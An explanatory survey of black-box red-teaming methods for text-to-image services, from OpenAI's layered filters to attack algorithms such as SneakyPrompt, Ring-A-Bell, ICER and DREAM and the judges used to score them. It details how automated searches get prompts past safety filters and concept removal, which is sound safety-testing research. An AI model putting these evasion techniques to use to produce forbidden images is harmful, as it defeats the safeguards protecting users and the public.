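# Black-box red-teaming of text-to-image systems with rule-based preference signals

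## How text-to-image services work and what an outside tester can see

A text-to-image system turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It uses an image model, a neural network trained on large numbers of captioned pictures. The operator adds filters and prompt-processing steps meant to keep sexual, violent or otherwise forbidden pictures from reaching users. Red-teaming such a system means searching for prompts that make it produce images its safeguards should have stopped.

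Developers red-team their own products before release. Outside researchers do it too, often on services whose inner workings the operator keeps private. Even rare failures matter because these services produce so many images. *Introducing Images 2.6* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's users generate 4 billion images a week, so a safeguard that failed once in a million images would still let through 4,000 a week.

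*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents RPG-RT (Rule-based Preference modeling Guided Red-Teaming), a method for testing closed text-to-image services. RPG-RT has a language model rewrite prompts, sends them to the service, and trains the language model on the responses. How much a tester can learn from a response depends on how the service handles the request.

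### From prompt to picture

ChatGPT Images 2.5 is a useful example because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, dated 8 September 2026, describes the system's checks in order. A system card is a document in which a developer sets out a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

A request can reach the image model by more than one route. Most people type it into ChatGPT. Developers send requests from their own programs through an API, and OpenAI's *Image generation* guide describes two. The Image API passes the prompt directly to the image model. The Responses API passes the request to a general language model, which calls the image model as a tool and can edit the picture over several turns.

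Before a prompt reaches the image generation system, a large language model first checks it against OpenAI's policies. The service refuses prompts that appear to break those policies, and OpenAI calls these upstream refusals. In its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI had assigned this step to safety classifiers, models that sort inputs into permitted and forbidden.

Requests that pass then go to a monitor, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model and trained to reason about content policy and the intent behind a prompt. The monitor checks all the text and every uploaded picture, and stops generation if any of it violates policy, which is called input blocking. OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures and prompts in combination, to catch malicious edits. Test cases in *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for models that both read and produce images,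 show why. In some, a harmless picture and a harmless instruction combine to produce a harmful result, and in others a series of innocent-looking edits does the same. A filter that looks at one input or one step at a time can miss both.

Next, a text encoder converts the words of the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that capture some of their meaning. These vectors guide the generation of the image. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture emerges. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the prompt and the pieces before it, much as a language model produces text. OpenAI (2025) described its older DALL·E as a diffusion model and the image generator built into GPT-4o as autoregressive. The company did not disclose which design Images 2.0 uses, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image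 model reasons before it draws*. An outside tester therefore cannot assume that a technique that exploits how diffusion models work is relevant to the current service.

The finished picture goes back to the monitor, which withholds it if it violates policy (output blocking). Pictures that pass reach the user with two marks of origin: C2PA metadata, an industry-standard record attached to the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks help people establish later where a picture came from, but they don't prevent harmful images.

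Some enforcement happens afterwards. For biological misuse, OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers to check conversations, and suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern. Developers may have to verify their organisation before they can use the image models. They can also attach an identifier for each end user to their requests, which OpenAI uses to detect abuse. A tester who sends thousands of suspicious prompts is visible to the company, so they may lose access partway through.

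OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026. Its *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for this version, covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. The layers described above are those of version 2.5, and results from testing that version may not apply to 2.6. The new release adds animated GIFs, for example, so one request can now produce a sequence of pictures for an output check to examine.

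### Three families of defence

All of OpenAI's blocking steps are safety filters, which inspect a prompt or a picture and can block it. The simplest filters compare the prompt with a list of forbidden words. Others are trained classifiers or, as in Images 2.5, models that reason about policy. Filters are separate from the image model, so an operator can tighten them without retraining it.

Concept removal acts on the image model and aims to stop it from depicting a certain kind of content, such as nudity, even when a user asks for it. One approach steers each generation away from the unwanted concept without changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Another retrains the weights until the words for the concept no longer produce it. Either way, the user normally still gets a picture, with the forbidden part missing or replaced.

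Safety alignment also changes the image model, but has a broader aim than concept removal. Developers train the model to favour acceptable pictures in general, roughly as they train chatbots to favour acceptable answers. The two methods overlap, since both can involve retraining the same weights. Images 2.0 offers a related commercial example, a thinking mode that reasons about a request before drawing. OpenAI trained it to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, so a request for a forbidden scene may produce a harmless scene on a similar theme. Developers can also intervene earlier by removing harmful material from the training data, and OpenAI uses safety classifiers for this too.

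Real services can combine these defences, which makes testing harder because they call for different tactics. A tester has to find a way to get a request past a filter, whereas concept removal lets the request through easily but requires the tester to bring back what the developers took out. Cao and colleagues criticise earlier black-box methods for assuming that the tester knows which kind of defence is in place, since a customer of a commercial service usually does not.

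### Which images count as harmful

Services and researchers use different lists of forbidden content. Nearly every list includes sexual content, violence and hate, and most also cover real people, whom a convincing fake can humiliate or misrepresent. In its evaluation of Images 2.5, OpenAI reports separate results for sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political content, abuse, and other wrongdoing. A residual category covers religious figures and compromising depictions of real people, among other things. Lee and colleagues divide image harms into seven categories and fifteen subcategories. RPG-RT's evaluation uses five categories: nudity, violence, politicians, discrimination and copyright.

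These lists overlap less than they seem to. OpenAI's results have no separate category for trademarks or copyright, though copyright is one of the five categories Cao and colleagues tested. A politician's face differs from gore as a target because one service may allow a portrait that another forbids. Some dangerous images do not look shocking. For Images 2.0, a bioweapons expert examined images such as infographics at OpenAI's request and found that a limited number were accurate enough to potentially help a novice with harmful tasks. In response, OpenAI added a biological-risk policy specifically for images, which it has kept in version 2.5. "Harmful" in a red-teaming result therefore always means harmful under a particular rule, and the tester's rule may differ from the operator's.

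### Levels of access

How a tester searches for failures depends on how much of the system is open to inspection.

With white-box access, the tester can read the image model's weights, its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing a picture) and its gradients. A gradient measures how much, and in which direction, an output changes when an input changes slightly. The tester can use gradients to calculate, step by step, which changes to a prompt move the picture closer to the forbidden content. White-box access also lets the tester check whether a model still represents a concept that it no longer draws on request. Developers have this access to their own models, and anyone has it to a model whose weights are public.

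A tester with grey-box access knows part of the system, usually the text encoder. The tester can then compute the encoder's representation of any prompt and search for differently worded prompts with nearly the same representation, but cannot see how the image model processes them.

With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and see the images or refusals that come back. Without gradients to follow, the tester has to make progress by trying prompts and comparing the responses. Cao and colleagues work in a strict version of this setting, in which the tester also does not know whether the service uses a filter before generation, a filter after it, or an image model with safety training. They also run a separate image model without defences to see what the original prompt would have produced if the service had none.

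Commercial interfaces do not fit the definition perfectly, and in some ways they show less than a tester might expect. A service may rewrite a prompt before drawing it. OpenAI's *Create image* reference includes a field for the revised prompt, but the company's current GPT image models do not return it. The DALL·E models went out of service on 12 May 2026. DALL·E 3 was one of the three commercial services in the RPG-RT experiments, so nobody can now repeat that part of the work on the original system.

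Customers have more control in other ways than the definition suggests. OpenAI's API lets them choose between the default moderation setting and a less restrictive one, "low". Black Forest Labs, the company behind the Flux image models, offers a tolerance scale from 0 (strictest) to 6, with 2 as the default. Results may also depend on whether a request goes through the API or ChatGPT. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complains that the API, even at "low", refused requests that ChatGPT carried out. This is one customer's experience, not a controlled comparison. Still, testers can't assume that a failure rate measured at one setting and through one route applies to the whole service.

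### Refusal, harmless image, harmful image

To an outside tester, every attempt ends in a refusal, an image that the tester's judge considers harmless, or an image that the judge considers harmful. The judge is the classifier, model or person the tester relies on to decide whether an image is harmful. The service supplies only the image or the refusal. Cao and colleagues number these outcomes as types 1 to 3 and base their whole method on them.

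| What the tester records | Type in RPG-RT | What may have happened inside |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | The prompt check refused the text, or the monitor blocked an input, or the monitor blocked a finished image |
| Harmless image | 2 | Concept removal or safety alignment changed the picture, or a filter held back other pictures, or the prompt was too weak |
| Harmful image | 3 | The defences failed, or the operator permits the image, or the judge made a mistake |

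A refusal is ambiguous because several layers can produce it. Suppose a tester sends two prompts to a service with checks like those of Images 2.5 and gets the same short refusal twice. The first prompt may have contained a suspicious word and never reached the image model. The second may have passed both input checks and produced a forbidden picture, which the monitor then blocked. The second prompt was much closer to success, with only one filter left to pass. RPG-RT therefore has no rule that ranks a harmless image above a refusal, since the refused prompt may have produced the image the tester wanted.

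Some services indicate which stage of moderation refused a request. Black Forest Labs returns the status "Request Moderated" if its system flagged the input and "Content Moderated" if it flagged the generated picture. The error message in *API Issue* has one field for the moderation stage, with the value "output", and another for the category of violation. Lee and colleagues separated the refusals of commercial models into those made by the surrounding system and those made by the model itself. These labels leave some details out. "Request Moderated" covers both prompts and uploaded pictures, and neither the Black Forest Labs statuses nor the message in *API Issue* shows how close the decision was. RPG-RT ignores this information and puts every refusal in type 1, which lets it work on services that give no reason but discards useful information from those that do.

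Harmless images are harder still to interpret, because concept removal or safety alignment may have prevented harmful ones. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 with adversarial prompts, 22.0% of images from the standard mode violated policy before any filtering, compared with 6.7% in thinking mode. OpenAI attributes the difference to training in safe transformation, but a customer looking at one of the harmless images could not tell that this training was responsible.

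A filter can also remove some of the images from a request and leave only harmless ones. The API lets a customer request up to ten images at once, but in *API Issue*, a user reports that it sometimes returns fewer than requested without an error. If a filter removed the missing images, a tester who sees only the rest may wrongly conclude that the prompt never produces anything forbidden. A tester can easily guard against this mistake by counting the images returned.

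A harmless image may also mean that the prompt was weak. Rewriting a request to get it past a filter can remove what made it harmful, and the image model then correctly draws a harmless scene. The model may also be bad at following instructions. Lee and colleagues point out that ordinary risk scores cannot separate a model with robust safety training from one that failed to draw what the prompt described. If an undefended image model draws a harmful picture from the same prompt, weak wording becomes a less likely explanation. It is still possible, because two image models can respond differently to the same prompt, and one model can produce quite different pictures from it on successive tries.

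### CLIP and cosine similarity

Testers also need to measure whether a picture still resembles the original request. A prompt that yields an unrelated harmful image is poor evidence about that request, and a search that rewarded only harm could end up repeating one trick. The standard tool for measuring resemblance is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. They produce vectors called embeddings, and were trained on captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. CLIP is used throughout this field. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image model that Cao and colleagues used in their experiments, has CLIP's text encoder, and one of the image filters they tested works on CLIP embeddings.

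To compare two embeddings, one treats them as arrows and asks how nearly they point in the same direction. Cosine similarity is the measure of this. One multiplies the vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means no alignment, and −1 means opposite directions.

Real CLIP embeddings have hundreds of entries, and single entries have no simple meaning. Suppose instead that an embedding had three entries, standing for "street", "crowd" and "violence". A violent street scene from an undefended model has the embedding (2, 2, 1), whose length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The service under test returns a peaceful picture of the same street and crowd, (2, 2, 0), with length √8, about 2.83. The products of matching entries add up to 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 2.83), about 0.94.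 On another attempt, the service returns a picture with a smaller crowd and more violence, (2, 1, 2), with length 3. The products again add up to 8, so the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3), about 0.89.

CLIP similarity can score a peaceful picture higher than the violent one the tester was looking for. Cao and colleagues identify this as its main weakness in red-teaming. It measures overall resemblance, so a high score may reflect shared harmful content or merely a shared background, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. Earlier methods used this score as the reward for their search. RPG-RT instead trains a small scoring model on top of CLIP that grades harmfulness and the rest of the scene separately.

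## How testers without model access search for prompts that fail

A black-box tester has to search by trial and error but cannot try every prompt, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 different ten-word prompts. Automated methods use the response to each prompt to choose the next one. They differ mainly in how they make that choice, which often depends on a guess about the kind of defence in place.

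### The search loop

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, describe a loop that most earlier methods share. The tester starts from a seed prompt, x, and sends it to the text-to-image system, G, which returns an image, G(x). A scoring function, S, usually an automatic classifier, rates how harmful the image is. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the tester keeps the prompt and starts again from another seed. If not, an update rule writes a new prompt from the old one and its score:

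x_next = Update(x, S(G(x)))

The tester repeats this until the score reaches the threshold or the budget for that seed runs out.

Refusals are a problem for this loop because they produce no image to score. Li, Wang and colleagues count a refusal as a safe result, like a harmless image. That makes sense when counting failures, since no harmful image reached the user. But it can misdirect the search, because a refused prompt may have come close to succeeding.

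### Replacing words

SneakyPrompt (Yang et al., 2024) starts from a request that a filter has blocked and tries to replace only the words that set off the filter. It searches for substitutes using reinforcement learning, which makes the program more likely to repeat choices that earned a high reward. The reward depends on whether the request gets through and, if it does, on how closely the image matches the original request.

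This design assumes that the main obstacle is a filter that reacts to particular words. Li, Wang and colleagues re-tested SneakyPrompt on sexual content, counting a prompt as successful if at least one of three images showed it. They found that 51.8% of prompts succeeded against a filter that combined a keyword list with a check for gibberish, but only 7.9% succeeded against Concept Ablation, a form of concept removal. A model with the concept removed still accepts the prompt, so disguising a word gains little. This result supports Cao and colleagues' complaint that black-box methods often depend on knowing the defence.

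In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable Are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?* (2023), Hsu, Tsai and colleagues tested models whose developers had tried to remove a concept. They suspected that removal often breaks only the link between a concept and the obvious words for it, leaving indirect associations in place. Their method searches for prompts entirely offline, using a public text encoder such as CLIP's, and queries the target model only after the prompts are finished.

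It first estimates a direction for the concept in the encoder's space. The tester collects N pairs of prompts that mean nearly the same thing, except that one of each pair contains the concept and the other does not. Writing f for the text encoder, the tester subtracts the embeddings within each pair and averages the differences:

c = (1/N) × Σ [f(prompt with concept) − f(prompt without concept)]

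Averaging removes much of what is specific to any one pair. The tester then adds a multiple of c to the embedding of the test prompt to get a target point f(P) + ηc, where η sets the strength of the concept. A genetic algorithm then searches for a sequence of words whose embedding is as close as possible to that point, by repeatedly mutating and recombining the best candidates.

Hsu and colleagues rewrote 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from I2P, a public collection of problematic prompts, and tested them on several concept removal methods. The rewritten prompts raised the rate of inappropriate images by more than 30% for most of these methods. The rewriting method uses no feedback from the target, so it cannot adapt when a defence works. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024) sent the published nudity prompts to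 six defended models and found success rates from 0% to 26.32%. All six used Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose text encoder comes from CLIP, so the offline encoder should have been a good match.

Both methods also tend to produce text that no person would write. Chin and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable under a statistical model of language. The average was about 3,000 for the original I2P prompts, 22,000 for SneakyPrompt and 70,000 for Ring-A-Bell. An operator could therefore filter out improbable text. When Li, Wang and colleagues tried such a filter against MMA-Diffusion, which also optimises individual words, the method's success rate fell to zero.

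### Learning from earlier attempts

FLIRT, by Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to write prompts, which avoids garbled ones. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from a few examples in their input without retraining. FLIRT gives the model a short list of prompts, asks for another of the same kind, and sends the new prompt to the target. A classifier checks the image, and prompts that do well can replace weaker ones on the list.

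FLIRT needs no knowledge of the defences, but it needs starting examples that already work. It also scores prompts only by the harm in the image, so nothing discourages openly harmful wording. *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used FLIRT to write 560 prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1 without added safeguards. About 70% produced an image that at least one detector flagged. Only 306 of the prompts passed three text detectors, and 178 (about 32% of the 560) both passed and produced a flagged image.

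ICER (in-context experience replay), Chin and colleagues' method, also feeds past attempts back as examples, but chooses them more carefully. Its database starts with three pairs of prompts, each an original and a rewritten version, and grows as the search succeeds. Each pair has two numbers, α and β, which start at 1. α increases when the pair helps produce a success, and β increases when it does not. ICER then chooses examples by Thompson sampling. It draws a random number for each pair from a Beta distribution, which tends to give higher values when α is large relative to β, and uses the three pairs with the highest draws.

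The randomness keeps the search from settling on one pair too early. For example, draws for an established pair with α = 4 and β = 2 average 4/6, or about 0.67. Draws for a new pair with α = β = 1 average only 0.5, but they will still exceed the established pair's a third of the time, so the search regularly tries new pairs while testing proven ones more often.

A language model then writes five candidate prompts from the chosen examples. ICER accepts a candidate only if a classifier finds the forbidden content in its image and that image has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the one the target returned for the original prompt. This check would not work on a service that refuses the original prompt, because there would be no image to compare. With all six defences in the study, the target did return an image, because those defences guide or retrain the image model.

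The researchers used 466 nudity prompts and 216 violence prompts that had failed against all six defended models. For nudity, ICER beat the best of seven rival methods on every model, by 5.6 to 18 percentage points. It succeeded on 48.71% of prompts against ESD, a widely used concept removal method, and on 17.60% against AdvUnlearn, the most resistant model. With three fixed, handwritten examples instead of the growing database, success against ESD was 15.24%. With random selection from the database, it was 43.35%. Most of the gain therefore came from reusing past attempts, and a smaller part came from Thompson sampling.

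### Looking at the picture

A classifier's score measures how harmful an image is, but doesn't show what is in it or why the prompt fell short. In *ART*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Li, Chen and colleagues add a model that can describe images. This vision-language model, the Guide Model, receives the latest prompt and image and suggests how to bring the image closer to a category of harm. A language model, the Writer Model, then revises the prompt accordingly. The researchers trained both models on about 15,600 prompts from a public gallery. Safety detectors had passed the text of these prompts but flagged the resulting images.

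ART requires prompts that look harmless, but its detectors check this only after the two models finish their conversation. During the search, neither model is told whether a prompt succeeded, and neither has access to earlier rounds. The team left safety filters and concept removal out of the main tests to measure the image models themselves. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 56.25% of ART's prompts both passed the text detectors and produced at least one flagged image in five tries.

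Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration (FGPI), by Xu and colleagues, uses the detectors' verdicts as feedback for a single vision-language model, which explains how the prompt and image fall short, plans a change, and rewrites the prompt. The team trained the model on more than 6,000 worked examples of this sequence. The method assumes that the text detectors are a fair substitute for whatever filter the target uses, and the main tests again ran without added safeguards.

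Starting from 560 seed prompts, FGPI reached a success rate of 76.61% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, compared with 50.89% for ART under the same rule and 28.04% for the seeds alone. FGPI's figure is for the version that does all three steps in one exchange. The published results for the longer version list 428 successes with safe prompts but only 424 successes overall, so at least one count is wrong. FGPI's training examples and seeds also came partly from the same prompt collection, which could have raised its score. When the model had to write its own prompts, it still reached 78.21% after three rounds.

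ADVPIE, a method from September 2026, leaves its models untrained and changes how they choose words. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, have one model write prompts while another, the judge, rates both prompt and image for harm on a scale from −1 to 1. The two ratings give a combined score:

score = 0.8 × image harm − 0.2 × prompt harm

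An image rated 0.9 from a mild prompt rated −0.5 scores 0.82, while the same image from an explicit prompt rated 0.9 scores 0.54. Every word or word fragment in the prompt gets this score. ADVPIE averages the scores over time and makes high-scoring words and fragments slightly more likely in later prompts, with a penalty for repetition. The writer also receives the most successful earlier prompts and a comparison of the last two attempts.

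ADVPIE treats a refusal as a sign that the prompt was too explicit and gives the words in it a lower rating. This is reasonable if a prompt filter refused the request, but if an output filter blocked a harmful picture, ADVPIE learns to avoid words that got the model to generate one.

On FLUX.1-schnell, an open image model, ADVPIE had a success rate of 49.64% and FLIRT had 40.50%, as judged by LLaVA Guard, a safety model that took no part in the search. ADVPIE also ranked first when human raters judged the results, but its success rate by majority vote was only 11.0%, compared with 5.5% for the runner-up, ART.

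### Learning a whole distribution

Most of these methods revise one prompt at a time. DREAM (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2026) instead trains a language model to generate failing prompts in bulk. RPG-RT and *GenBreak* (2025) also train their prompt generators on the target's responses, with GenBreak using reinforcement learning, but DREAM's training goal explicitly includes prompt variety.

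For prompts x that the language model generates with probability p(x), training minimises the average of three terms:

E_align(x) + λ × E_div(x) + (1/β) × log p(x)

The alignment term, E_align, is low when the picture matches a short description of the forbidden content. The diversity term, E_div, is the average similarity between prompts, so it is low when they differ in meaning. The last term discourages the model from putting all its probability on a few prompts. The constants λ and β set the balance between the terms, and this β is unrelated to the one in ICER.

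Training a language model normally requires gradients through every step from prompt to score, which a closed service does not provide. DREAM estimates them by trial. It shifts all the model's weights slightly in a random direction, generates a batch of prompts and images, and calculates the loss, L, which is the total it is trying to reduce. Then it shifts the weights the opposite way and repeats the measurement. With θ for the weights, Δ for the random direction and ε for the size of the shift, the estimate is:

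g = [L(θ + εΔ) − L(θ − εΔ)] / (2ε) × Δ

If the loss is 0.50 after the first shift and 0.54 after the second, training moves in the first direction. A single estimate is very noisy, so DREAM averages several in the early steps and carries information from older estimates into later ones. These changes raised the success rate against Concept Ablation from 45.9% to 76.0%.

DREAM makes no assumption about the defences, and a refusal gives a poor alignment score. Li, Wang and colleagues sampled 1,024 prompts for each target and drew three images from each. Against RECE, a concept removal method, 91.3% of the prompts produced sexual content at least once, compared with 52.2% for the best competing method. On violent content behind a text classifier, DREAM reached 42.5%, below the 46.4% reached by JailFuzzer, which uses several models to mutate prompts. These rates are not comparable with ICER's,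 because DREAM may generate any prompt that yields the forbidden content, whereas ICER has to recover the scene in a particular request.

### How many queries a search needs

Researchers usually report success rates, but the number of queries a method needs also matters when a service charges for each image or suspends suspicious accounts. This number varies widely between methods.

| Method | What the tester sends to the target |
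|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | A new series of queries for each blocked request |
| Ring-A-Bell | Nothing during the search, only finished prompts |
| FLIRT | 80 rounds per category of harm in the comparison by Xu and colleagues |
| ART | 255 prompts per category, then five images for each prompt that passes the text detectors |
| ICER | Up to 2,000 rounds of five candidates for nudity, and 1,000 rounds for violence |
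| FGPI | Up to three rounds per seed in the main comparison, with five images to evaluate each prompt |
| DREAM | About 20,000 images in training, then three for each finished prompt |
| ADVPIE | 20 rounds of three images per seed, or 19,800 images for all 330 seeds |

The figure for DREAM comes from using batches of 32 prompts, two measurements per estimate and about 300 training steps. Li, Wang and colleagues assume that the tester owns the system and has the resources for this. Training takes about 12 hours, after which the model can produce more than 1,000 effective prompts in about five minutes. They estimate that DREAM takes less total time than FLIRT only when the tester wants more than 500 effective prompts. A trained model can also be adapted to a new target. A model trained against Concept Ablation reached 68.5% against ESD after 50 further steps, close to the 72.1% for a model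 trained on ESD from the start.

Stopping after a fixed number of rounds can also make a system look safer than it is. Chin and colleagues let ICER continue until 300 rounds in a row had found nothing new, and its success rate against ESD rose to 60.94%. ADVPIE's success rate kept rising for about 250 rounds, while its main tests ran for only 20.

### Malicious users and ordinary users

SneakyPrompt, Ring-A-Bell and ICER imitate someone who wants a forbidden picture and keeps trying after the system fails to produce it. ICER's similarity check serves this purpose, since such a person wants a particular scene. ART, FGPI and ADVPIE search for harmless wording that leads to harmful images. Li, Chen and colleagues argue that these failures matter more for most people, because the great majority of users mean no harm but may still receive a disturbing picture. A prompt filter offers little protection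 against such failures because the text contains nothing objectionable to block.

FLIRT and DREAM fall between these aims because they look for any prompt that produces the chosen content, whether or not the wording reveals the intent.

Testers search deliberately for harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images, so their results show that such prompts exist, but not how often ordinary users type them. ART's Writer Model receives a category of harm and related keywords, and has 50 rounds to pursue them. FGPI learned strategies from Adversarial Nibbler, a public competition in which people deliberately wrote innocent-looking prompts that cause unsafe images.

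As a control closer to everyday use, the ART researchers tested 255 captions from a dataset of ordinary photographs and found that 16 of them (6.27%) led to a flagged image. They attribute this mainly to oversensitive detectors. ART's figures also depend on generous counting, since any of six detectors could flag any of five images. For sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original study reports a 48.63% success rate, while Li, Wang and colleagues measured 14.9% using three images and a single, more cautious classifier.

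### Why variety matters

A search may find 1,000 failing prompts that all exploit the same weakness, and its success rate does not measure this repetition. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 without safeguards, FLIRT and DREAM had almost the same success rate for sexual content (91.8% and 92.2%), but FLIRT's prompts were much more repetitive. The average cosine similarity between prompts was 0.77 for FLIRT, compared with 0.50 for DREAM and 0.49 for the human-written prompts in I2P.

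DREAM's diversity term lowered its success rate against Concept Ablation from 90.8% to 76.0%, but also reduced average similarity from 0.70 to 0.56. A team that judged methods by success rate alone would choose the more repetitive version.

Developers repairing a model have a practical reason to prefer varied prompts. Li, Wang and colleagues retrained a separate copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each method's prompts, then tested every copy on every set of prompts. The copy trained on DREAM's prompts had the lowest failure rate on every set, including those it was not trained on. The other copies often still failed on prompts from methods they were not trained on. The greater variety of DREAM's prompts is a likely reason, but the experiment did not separate variety from other differences between the prompt sets.

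Similarity scores measure differences in wording or meaning, but two prompts can differ in both and still exploit the same gap. Chin and colleagues therefore had a language model label the strategy behind each successful prompt, then calculated an effective number of strategies, which stays low if one strategy dominates. ICER scored 5.41, Ring-A-Bell 2.56 and FLIRT 2.38. Without its growing database of past successes, ICER scored only 1.61, so the database widened the search.

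Measures of variety in wording and in strategy can disagree. FGPI's prompts overlapped less in wording than the seed prompts did, but Xu and colleagues found one strategy in 59.6% of 500 successes and another in only 2.6%. The rare strategy may seldom work, or the model may seldom use it. Counting a search's successes can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the full set of prompts on which a system fails.

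## How harmful images are recognised and successes counted

A success rate depends on the judge and on the rule for combining its decisions into one percentage. Researchers choose different judges and rules, so the same method can look strong in one paper and weak in another.

### Detectors for nudity and violence

The usual judge for sexual content is NudeNet, an open-source detector that labels body parts and gives each one a confidence score. Cao and colleagues count an image as a success if NudeNet finds exposed buttocks, genitals, an anus or a female breast. Other researchers use broader definitions. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies as nudity, so an ordinary beach photograph could count as a success. The minimum confidence score also varies. It is 0.45 in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*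 (2026) and 0.6 in *Beyond Text Prompts*. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses 0.8 because lower settings produced many false alarms.

*VisualErase* (2026), which presents a concept removal method, reports that NudeNet can flag male torsos, armour, puppets, covered people and blurred patches. The paper uses a stricter rule that requires recognisable explicit anatomy. On 83 labelled images, this rule found 15 of the 19 real cases and flagged nothing else.

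Another concept removal study, *TEA* (2026), compared NudeNet with the safety model LLaVA Guard on the same pictures from FLUX.1-dev, an open image model. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of them and LLaVA Guard flagged 11.50%. Some of this gap may come from different standards rather than mistakes, since one rule can count a bare midriff as nudity while another does not. But the researchers found clothed people among the images that NudeNet flagged after concept removal.

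Detectors also miss harmful content. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a nudity detector achieved only 68% to 73.33% accuracy, even though researchers had picked images in which nudity was easy to recognise.

To detect violence, Cao and colleagues use Q16, a classifier built on CLIP and named after question 16 of a standard questionnaire for documenting datasets, which asks about offensive content. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022), its developers used it to find inappropriate pictures in large image collections. Q16 looks for inappropriate content in general, so an image that is offensive in some other way can be counted as violent. It also misses some harmful images. *UnsafeBench* (2024), a test of image safety classifiers, found 58 hateful images that both Q16 and GPT-4V, a vision-language model, had classified as safe.

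Q16's threshold also affects how many images count as harmful. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*, present MIND, a method that tries to infer which defences a system uses. They raised the threshold from the common 0.5 to 0.9 because Q16 was flagging too many harmless pictures.

### Judges that measure something else

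A judge that makes few mistakes can still measure the wrong thing. For politicians, Cao and colleagues use a celebrity classifier and count a success if the target, Barack Obama or Donald Trump, is among its top five predictions, so an image can succeed even if the classifier ranks four other people higher. For the copyright category, they use OWL-ViT, which finds objects from a text description, to look for Nike and Apple trademarks. Finding a logo shows that the system can draw it, but not that the image infringes anyone's rights.

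The discrimination test has a much more serious flaw. It uses the skin-colour classifier CASCo and counts faces with darker skin tones as unsafe, so it measures how often a system draws people with darker skin, not whether the images are discriminatory. A respectful portrait of a Black doctor could count as a success, and the test would miss a hateful caricature of a light-skinned group.

As one would expect from such a test, all six methods with a reported result scored between 48.56% and 69.44% against Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers image generation away from unwanted content. RPG-RT scored highest, but that score doesn't measure its ability to find discriminatory images. RPG-RT also trains on the test's verdicts, so it learns to write prompts that produce darker-skinned faces. A developer who used the results to repair a model could make it less likely to depict dark-skinned people,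 and so introduce discrimination.

Test prompts can have the same problem. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined prompts from an earlier study of language models and judged that only one of ten meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. They argue that success rates can be compared when they estimate comparable quantities and each validly measures its quantity. The discrimination test fails the second condition no matter how accurately CASCo classifies skin.

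### Vision-language models and people

A vision-language model can apply a written definition of harm to an image, which makes it more flexible than a body-part detector. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) replaced NudeNet with such a model because NudeNet is weak on synthetic images.

In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) compared several judges with human labels on about 1,300 images. They report precision, the share of flagged images that people also considered explicit violations, and recall, the share of explicit violations that the judge flagged. The table gives their results for nudity on two commercial services, DALL·E 3 and Google's Nano Banana 2.

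| Judge | DALL·E 3: precision / recall | Nano Banana 2: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% |
| InternVL2, a vision-language model | 35% / 79% | 29% / 95% |
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% |
| CLIP-NSFW, a classifier | 25% / 11% | 28% / 77% |

NudeNet missed 92% of the explicit images from DALL·E 3, although other researchers found that it flags too many images. Both can be true because open models often produce pictures with a lot of bare skin, while explicit images that get through a commercial service may be less obvious. Gemini did better overall, but the annotators judged that a third of the DALL·E 3 images it flagged were not explicit. The comparison also somewhat favours Gemini, because the annotators came from the research team, which had revised Gemini's criteria after inspecting its false alarms in pilot runs.

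People also disagree with each other. Their agreement is often measured with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Kharlapenko and colleagues report a kappa of 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for categories such as violence and hate. Agreement can be higher when the choice is simpler. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 images as safe or unsafe, with a kappa of 0.786. They settled their disagreements by discussion, and three classifiers then matched the final labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images.

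ADVPIE shows how much the choice of judge can change a result. Ma and colleagues scored the method with three automatic judges and had three people assess a sample from each open model.

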